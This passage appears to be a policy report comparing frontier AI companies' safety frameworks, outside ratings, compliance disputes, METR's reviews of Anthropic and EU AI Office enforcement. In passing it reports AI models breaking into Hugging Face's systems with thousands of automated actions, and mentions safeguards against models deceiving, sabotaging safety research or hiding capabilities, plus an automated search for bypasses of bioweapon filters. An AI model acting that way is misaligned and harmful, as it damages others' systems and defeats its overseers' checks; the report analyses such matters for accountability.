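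METR's original 2023 proposal also let a company continue because of its rivals, as a last resort and if it openly disclosed the danger. Anthropic's new policy includes comparable disclosure. But METR treated continuing as an exception to a general duty to stop, whereas Anthropic now commits to stop only in specified cases.

### Provisions that became stronger

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also added substantial new duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its models' dangerous abilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April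 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had to approve the choice of reviewers and has been able to request further reviews.

Anthropic also now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding but allow outsiders to check progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, completing a goal due the following January. The new duties make it easier to see what risks Anthropic is taking, but they do less to limit those risks than the old pause commitment did.

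OpenAI's version 2 made at least one threshold stricter. In the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws "across all software projects", or carry out new kinds of attack on its own. In version 2, the first test requires success only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model would meet it sooner. OpenAI also introduced reports on whether its safeguards are sufficient, alongside its existing reports on what models can do.

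Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's 2026 framework both strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Meta's 57 additions are by far the most in any revision. Some of them, which concern loss of control, bring the framework closer to the EU Code.

### Movement towards and away from the EU Code

A change that Zhu counts as a weakening can still bring a framework closer to the EU Code in one respect. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest with a general criterion "incorporating a margin of security". Zhu counts the loss of the number as a weakening. But the Code's risk tiers must measure an ability, which the number did not do, and the Code also requires a safety margin. The change brought xAI closer to the Code on the margin, though the new wording is no more measurable than the old.

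Several older changes did move companies away from what the Code would soon require, and Anthropic announced all three of its own:

- In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold, because it thought the science too immature to set a precise figure. The Code requires some margin of this kind.
- In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define tests for the next safety level before it needed them. The Code requires at least one tier that no model has reached.
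- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard must stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger. The Code's security goal includes insiders.
- In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research. The Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation and for all four kinds of weapon.

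After the Code appeared in July 2025, companies mostly expanded their coverage of its risks. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework that September, and Anthropic added provisional tiers for manipulation to its separate compliance framework in March 2026. Over the same period, companies have loosened their commitments to stop.

The Code may also lead companies to reduce some commitments to the legal minimum. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. The Code requires a yearly assessment, and Microsoft's changelog gives the reason for the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

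Changes like these also make older scores outdated. In July 2026 Naver removed the testing schedule for which Stelling and colleagues had given it 90 percent.

### Whether companies have to list their changes

The Seoul commitments, California's SB 53 and the EU Code all require companies to explain changes to their frameworks, but none clearly requires them to list every commitment that changed. Zhu found that 60 percent of changes were unannounced in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 percent in the five after it. These are too few revisions to tell whether the law had any effect.

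xAI's record is harder to defend under any of these rules. Zhu found 44 material changes in its June 2026 revision and no public account of them. xAI may have sent a changelog to the AI Office, but that would not satisfy its Seoul promise to explain changes publicly. Whether it broke Californian law depends partly on what counts as a "material modification", which the law does not define.

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a different text still labelled version 1.1. The new text covered only models that exceeded the most capable ones available, and no longer those that matched them.

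Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. A marked-up copy of the old text comes close to this, and Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu found that the copy for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully announced only three. Readers of the copy still had to work out for themselves whether the other two strengthened or weakened the policy.

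## Repeated ratings over time

Zhu counts every change equally, but raters weigh provisions against each other, so repeating a rating under the same rules could show the net effect of the changes. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, and SaferAI has rated companies four times since October 2024.

In the institute's series, grades for frameworks rose a good deal between late 2024 and late 2025, partly because companies without a framework wrote one. They have hardly changed since. Many of the smaller changes in both series could be due to the raters rather than the companies.

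### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The series begins with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Each cell below gives a company's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, followed by its grade for safety frameworks.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, D+ | 2.64, C | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, B- |
| OpenAI | 1.32, D- | 2.10, C | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C+ |
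| Google DeepMind | 1.55, D- | 1.76, D+ | 2.08, C+ | 2.01, C |
| Meta | 0.65, F | 1.06, D+ | 1.10, D+ | 1.32, C- |
| xAI | 0.75, F | 1.23, D+ | 1.17, D+ | 0.65, D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11, F | 0.62, F | 1.12, D- | 0.88, D- |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37, F | 1.02, F | 0.47, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98, F | 0.87, D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33, F |

Six companies appear in all four editions. Their average overall score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, before falling to 1.63. Their framework grades, converted to numbers on the institute's scale, averaged 0.45, 1.32, 1.70 and 1.73. The typical company in this group therefore moved from an F to a C- on frameworks in a year and stayed there.

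The largest improvement came between the first two editions, although the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) describes only "modest progress by some companies in certain domains". Some of the improvement in frameworks was certainly real. Meta and xAI both rose from an F to a D+ after publishing their first frameworks in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft.

Anthropic's rise from D+ to C is harder to credit to the company. The changelog in Anthropic's policy dates version 2.0 to October 2024, shortly before the first edition, and lists only versions 2.1 and 2.2 between then and the second edition. Those two revisions loosened Anthropic's promise to define tests in advance and narrowed its main security standard. If the first panel read version 2.0, the grade rose even though the policy had become weaker in at least two respects.

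### The fall in 2026

Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the average score of the eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16, from 1.56 to 1.39. DeepSeek lost 0.55 and xAI lost 0.52, together accounting for 70 percent of all points lost. Without these two companies, the average fell by only 0.04. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost a combined 0.11, and Meta was the only company to gain, by 0.22.

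Axios reported the results as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode. The reviewers' comments on pause commitments support that reading, but the scores do not. The four companies that the institute criticised for weakening those commitments gained 0.03 on average, while the decline in scores came from companies that had promised much less.

The domain grades are more informative than the totals. The average grade across the eight companies, converted to numbers, fell by 0.59 for risk assessment, 0.41 for governance and 0.30 for information sharing. It rose by about 0.1 in each of the other three domains, including frameworks. The institute grades risk assessment on the tests companies have carried out rather than their promises, so the panel's view of conduct worsened while its view of the written frameworks changed little.

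Even the small rise for frameworks is doubtful. Most of it came from Alibaba, which moved from an F to a D- without publishing a framework. Letter grades also exaggerate some changes. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. Anthropic's winter score for frameworks was 2.65, so a gain of 0.05 would have raised its grade to a B-. Meta needed only 0.08 more to reach a C-.

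### What else can move a grade

The institute has continued to use absolute standards, so one company's improvement does not lower another's grade, and it has kept the same four indicators in the frameworks domain since Summer 2025. But the rest of the index has changed with every edition.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
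| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

The number of indicators for the first edition comes from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

**New companies** can create a trend in the average score even if no other company's score changes. Mistral entered in 2026 with the lowest score. Between the last two editions, the average for all companies fell by 0.28, while the average for the eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16.

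**New and relocated indicators** matter most when comparing domains. In Summer 2025, a company's lobbying on AI safety laws counted towards governance. By winter the institute had moved it to information sharing and added indicators for signing the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. Over the same period, Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from D to C-, while its information sharing grade fell from B to C. Reviewers disliked Google's lobbying, so moving that indicator would tend to raise the first grade and lower the second, though the company also disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy that autumn.

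**Changes to the panel** are harder to assess because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Two of the eight winter reviewers left before Summer 2026, and one new reviewer joined. If a replacement graded every company half a point lower than the departing reviewer had, every overall score would fall by 0.07 with seven reviewers in each domain, or by 0.17 with three. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, and the average fell by about 0.17. However, a uniformly stricter panel cannot be the main explanation, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores barely changed.

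The Chinese companies' scores suggest a shift in grading. Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose by at least half a point in Winter 2025, then fell back in 2026, when Alibaba also fell. Scores that move together like this are more likely to have a common cause than to reflect separate decisions at each company. In winter, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers commended practices that Chinese law requires, such as incident reporting. The 2026 panel was also briefed on Chinese rules, but it seems to have given less credit for the practices they require.

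Five companies answered the survey for each of the last two editions, with Meta replacing xAI in the latest one. Meta's overall score was the only one to rise, and xAI's had the second-largest fall. Answering the survey counts in a company's favour, but Meta had also published a new framework, so the survey does not fully explain its rise.

#### A standard that becomes stricter

Raters can also request more information for a category without changing its name. For its Summer 2026 ratings, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and commercial dependence on them. Reviewers then criticised evaluators' lack of independence, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment fell from B to C+. The companies' tests may have become less independent, or the reviewers may have learned more about existing arrangements.

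Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a clearer example from a neighbouring field. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy that year, and companies scored worse. A reader who looked only at the scores might conclude that companies had become more secretive.

A stricter standard may be justified. If a model becomes able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, safeguards that were adequate a year earlier may no longer be, and a panel should arguably grade the same framework lower. The EU Code's requirement that frameworks be "state-of-the-art" reflects a similar idea. But a grade can then fall either because a company is doing less or because its models need stronger safeguards, and the grade alone does not distinguish the two.

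A company's grade can change by one step on the letter scale even when its framework has not changed. The institute's sheets for the last two editions list the same OpenAI framework, from April 2025, and the same xAI framework, from August 2025. OpenAI's grade for frameworks stayed at C+, but xAI's fell from D+ to D. Google DeepMind's grade also fell, from C+ to C, even though Zhu found that version 3.1 of its framework strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Reviewers said that the company had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, which suggests that they were reacting to changes made before the latest revision.

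### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's first round of ratings, in October 2024, is a poor baseline because SaferAI had changed what it counted by July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that the first round covered all public documents, including system cards and research papers, whereas the later study covers only frameworks. In July 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than they had in the first round, and Google DeepMind lost second place to OpenAI. Google DeepMind publishes a good deal of safety research but makes few firm commitments in its framework, so the new rule would have lowered its score even if the company had changed nothing.

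The next two rounds are easier to compare. The December figures include the small revisions that SaferAI made in 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

The average fell from 25.6 percent to 24.8 percent. Knowing how much SaferAI's figures can change when the frameworks stay the same helps in judging whether this drop is meaningful.

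Stelling and colleagues give the peer ceiling as 54 percent in their summary and 51 percent in their table of results. The whole difference comes from one of the four parts, analysis and evaluation, for which they give a ceiling of 39 percent in one place and 28 percent in the other. Each part counts for a quarter of the total, so this 11-point difference changes the total by about three points.

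The lower figure is almost certainly a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score for that part, which could be the ceiling only if no other company scored higher on any criterion in it. Meta did score higher on risk tolerance, so the true ceiling must be above 28 percent. The 54 percent figure is therefore better, but a reader who took 51 percent from one version of the study and 54 percent from the next could easily have wrongly reported progress.

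Researchers also change individual marks when they reconsider them. The revision that put OpenAI ahead of Meta in analysis and evaluation changed both companies' scores for that part by three points, although the frameworks had not changed. A three-point change in one part changes a company's total by a little under one point, so the one-point falls for Anthropic and Meta are too small to interpret. A change of three points or more in a company's total would deserve attention, especially if readers could trace it to new wording in the framework.

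xAI's two-point fall is below that level, but new wording does help to explain it. Between the two rounds the company replaced its draft framework with a final version, and Stelling and colleagues note that it removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. The score and the text agree on the direction of the change, which makes this the most believable movement in the table.

Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that others can track progress. This is an advantage over the AI Safety Index, and the series should become more useful as it grows. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the institute. The scores above predate Anthropic's version 3.0, Meta's 2026 framework and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, so they leave out the revisions that matter most to whether the gap has narrowed.

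### Documents written for regulators

Some companies have begun to write separate documents for the EU and California, and these provide most of the evidence for a narrowing gap. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and updated it in March 2026. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and in July it described how its practices follow the EU Code.

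Anthropic's compliance framework supplements its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the institute's grading sheet, the older policy concerns extreme risks, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", while the compliance framework starts with much smaller harms, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. Those figures closely follow California's law. A cyberattack that used a model and caused $2 billion in damage would fall within the compliance framework, but would probably not be catastrophic in the older policy's sense.

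The compliance framework adds tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation. Under it, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the scale and probability of harm. This standard is closer to the EU Code than weighing risks against benefits is.

But some gaps remain even when both documents count:

- The compliance framework applies mainly to models that Anthropic releases to others. Some internal uses may fall under it too, while others go through separate processes that the company is still developing. The EU Code also covers development, and California's law covers internal use.
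- Neither document sets out how Anthropic would look for entirely new kinds of risk before releasing a model, which was also among the weakest points in SaferAI's scores.

OpenAI's documents also add to its older policy. They make OpenAI's practices easier to compare with the Code, but explaining how existing practices satisfy a rule is weaker evidence of change than making a new commitment.

The two raters have treated these documents differently.

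| Document | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Reviewers received it alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy | Left out, because SaferAI considered the older policy more comprehensive |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Not among the documents listed for OpenAI's framework grade | Appeared after the scoring |
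| OpenAI's July 2026 account | Appeared after the evidence closed on 3 June | Appeared after the scoring |

This may have affected the grades. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in the first edition that included its compliance framework, even though the company had just given up its unilateral pause commitment. OpenAI's stayed at C+, based on a single document from April 2025. The difference could partly reflect which documents the institute put on its sheets. For Meta, the sheets list both the 2025 framework and the 2026 version that replaced it, so a reviewer could have given credit for a provision that no longer applied.

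Meta's new framework is nevertheless one of the better examples of a company closing a gap. Its "critical" tier used to apply only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. According to the institute's summary, it now also applies if continuing to develop a model could "substantially contribute" to one. The new framework also describes two catastrophic outcomes from loss of control, which the old one did not cover. Both changes are in the main policy, so readers do not have to combine two documents to find them.

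Some of the agreement between company documents and the law exists because lawmakers drew on the companies' own frameworks, which GovAI points out were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Where lawmakers adopted what companies were already doing, a company can meet the requirement without changing anything. Changes in areas where the rules went further than the frameworks, such as Anthropic's tiers for manipulation, are therefore better evidence of progress.

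How much further companies have to go also depends on how regulators interpret these rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. If California accepts general descriptions of thresholds, for instance, companies could comply with frameworks as vague as those SaferAI marked down.

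## Checks of company conduct against written commitments

A better framework reduces risk only if the company follows it. Outsiders without legal powers can check whether it does from what the company publishes, from incidents that become public, and occasionally from inside the company with its permission. The broadest such check covers promises that are simpler and older than the safety frameworks.

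### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies against these commitments. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the study as evidence that companies have fulfilled voluntary commitments unevenly.

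The White House drew up these pledges before any company had published a safety framework. They contain no capability thresholds or pause commitments, so the scores do not show whether companies follow their frameworks or the Seoul commitments. Ten of the sixteen companies also made the Seoul commitments, and those ten averaged about 63 percent.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

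A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which is different from showing that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was to report to the public, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly on them.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. Only the lower figure fits their other findings. The commitment has three indicators, and none of the five companies that scored above zero met all three, so together they met at most ten of the 48 possible, or 21 percent. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, but for each indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably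 say more without helping thieves.

The next weakest result was for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, mainly through bounties. Companies averaged 34 percent, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poorer excuse here, because a bounty works only if people know about it.

Some individual indicators were also rare:

- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.
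- The same two were the only companies whose tests covered all the risks the White House had listed.
- Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, but many earned the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average would fall to about 47 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step towards a vague promise, even if the company acted against that promise elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

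### Late and missing documentation

Individual cases can test a particular promise more closely than an average can. Two of the best known, both from 2025, concern system cards.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available, which happened in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

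Google had promised the White House to report on significant new models, and in Seoul it had promised public transparency about how it managed risk. Neither promise had a deadline that would settle the dispute. But people outside the company were already using the model during those three weeks, so the reason for publishing the information still applied even though the model was called experimental.

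xAI's record that year includes a clearer breach. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The revision appeared on 20 August, about three months late. In the meantime, on 9 July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until it issued a model card in August.

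The missed deadline for the framework is easy to judge because xAI had set a date. The missing system card is harder to judge. Not publishing one was poor practice by the standards of other leading developers, but the Seoul commitments call for transparency without specifying a document, so it is hard to point to the exact sentence that xAI broke.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

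OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks.

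OpenAI's reading is reasonable as policy, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities to sabotage anything. It is weaker as a defence against the complaint, because a company that decides what a rule means when the rule already applies has considerable freedom to favour itself. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and, according to Fortune, tried to clarify the clause in the safety report released with the model.

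Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's reading, someone would still have to establish whether the model had that kind of autonomy, and OpenAI holds most of the relevant evidence. The case therefore remains an allegation. It also arose partly because OpenAI had been open about the model's cyber risk. Without that disclosure, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

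METR has been able to look further inside one company, Anthropic, whose policy requires it to publish regular risk reports. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the risks from automating AI research. The key question there was whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, which would cross a threshold in its policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace is compared with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that Anthropic only has to expect the doubling for the threshold to be crossed.

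In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

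METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters for policy because models beyond the threshold count as "highly capable", which brings in Anthropic's conditional commitments to delay and stricter rules on outside review. The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's own doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, which readers needed to know.

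METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on the subject in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February 2026 risk report. METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

#### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR also published its own estimate, in which most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

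Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October.

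These ranges are too wide for the published evidence to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in August. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it by then. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In its current form, the threshold has always depended partly on expectations, so an outsider would need Anthropic's internal forecasts from August to know whether the company should have reported meeting it then.

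#### What METR saw and what readers did not

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Brinsa reports that Anthropic showed METR unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal data on training, and let it question researchers about what the data meant. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny adds that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

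METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It still noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

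Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. The argument is serious because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But with the details redacted, the public has to trust METR on the most important points.

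The terms of such reviews vary a good deal. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a lighter review of another part of the same report, on models that might act against their developers' wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and its reviewers saw much less than those who worked on the later review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

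### A delay the framework did not require

Companies can also do more than they have promised. On 30 November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects including alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

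Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic had given up its promise to pause unilaterally nine months earlier. Its current policy still requires a delay in two situations, but neither seems to have arisen. Anthropic almost certainly lacked the necessary lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a race in which leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei also did not claim that every competitor had contained the risk. The delay therefore seems to have gone beyond what the framework required, which is evidence against the view that a company will do only what its framework obliges it to do.

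The delay is weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do next time. The company chose its length and has not published a test for whether its security and alignment are good enough to resume in January. Outsiders also cannot check how ready it was to start in November. The old commitment would have required Anthropic to pause until it fixed any shortfall in safeguards, whereas it can end a voluntary delay when it decides it has waited long enough.

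### Why conduct is hard to measure

Vague commitments are nearly impossible to break. xAI wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement, so it could comply without notifying anyone. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House pledges, in which companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. Precise promises create more opportunities for failure, because a company can miss a deadline but can't be late if it promised only to revise its framework "as appropriate."

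Breaches also tend to surface by chance. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular repository of open-source AI tools, reported that an attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later, according to KQED, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released. The attack does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its framework. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack and a reason to publish them, but outsiders have no such record when a company skips a test or overrules its risk officer.

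For these reasons, the known cases are not a fair sample. Suppose two companies each break one in ten of their commitments. The first has made 50 specific commitments and publishes enough for outsiders to check 30 of them. The second has made ten and publishes enough to check two. Outsiders would expect to find three breaches at the first company and probably none at the second. Counting known breaches would therefore tend to penalise the more open company. The lack of known breaches at companies such as Naver and Magic also does not show that they have kept their commitments.

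### Proposals for compliance reviews

A compliance review would check a company's conduct on a planned basis instead of relying on chance discoveries. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent outside body assess whether a company is following its framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including security risks from sharing sensitive information, extra expense and possible damage to the company's reputation. Their options range from minimal to comprehensive, depending on who the reviewers are, what evidence they see, how they judge compliance and how much is published.

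For the invented company with the novice trial, a reviewer would start with dates and records, checking whether the trial finished before the release and whether it used the groups and threshold that the framework describes. The reviewer would also check what the filter tests showed on the day the chief risk officer approved the release, whether anyone overruled that decision, and, if the filters failed, whether work on the next model stopped. These checks require test logs, minutes and interviews, but the reviewer does not need to decide whether the trial was a good way to measure biological risk.

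A reviewer would also need the earlier versions of the framework and their dates, so that a company could not pass by deleting a commitment shortly before the review. Companies would similarly need to record how they interpret ambiguous clauses in advance. If OpenAI had recorded how it interpreted the disputed safeguard before it developed GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer could have checked the release against that interpretation.

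G42 and Anthropic have already accepted a limited form of this in their frameworks. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun hosting such evaluators. They could notice problems that a yearly reviewer would miss, because they would be present when staff made decisions. They might also grow close to the people they check. METR's experience shows that good access does not guarantee a report that readers can verify.

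Wang and colleagues make a more modest proposal, that companies report what they have done about each part of a commitment six months after making it. This would make it easier to interpret a company's silence about a commitment, though it would not catch a company that lied.

Redactions should hinder compliance reviews less than they hindered METR's assessment. METR was trying to explain how fast Anthropic's research was moving and why, and much of the evidence for that could help a competitor. A compliance reviewer might check whether a company ran a test before releasing a model. The answer is usually yes or no, and the reviewer can publish it without revealing how the test works.

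## Examination by regulators and outside auditors

Anthropic could refuse METR's requests and redact its findings, but companies cannot do the same with a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand evidence from the companies it supervises, and companies that withhold it risk a fine. By early December, the Commission had sent several sets of questions but announced no findings, so these inquiries had not yet measured the gap.

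### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to a European Commission FAQ, companies had to notify the Commission during that year when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office also held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports that the Office still prefers to begin with these dialogues and may use its formal powers if they do not resolve its concerns.

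The formal powers range from mild to drastic:

- The Office can request documents and information. A company that does not reply can receive a second request and then a fine.
- It can evaluate a model, either with its own staff or through independent experts.
- It can require a company to correct a failing or reduce a risk.
- In serious cases, it can have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

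The maximum fine for poor safeguards under the EU AI Act is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The fixed sum is higher only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, so a company has a stronger reason to be accurate when answering the AI Office than when answering the Future of Life Institute's survey.

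These powers would let the Office settle questions that outside researchers could not. It could read the full framework instead of the public summary, see what safety margin a company uses, and check test records against what the company said it would do. If it inspected the hypothetical company that ran the novice trial, it could ask for the raw results and then test the filters itself.

The Office also needs ways to learn about breaches, since most leave no public trace. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a secure tool through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. An employee who knew that a company had skipped a test could report it through the secure tool.

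### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On safety, the Commission wanted to know:

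- how companies stop people, or AI systems, from stealing their models;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of their models after release.

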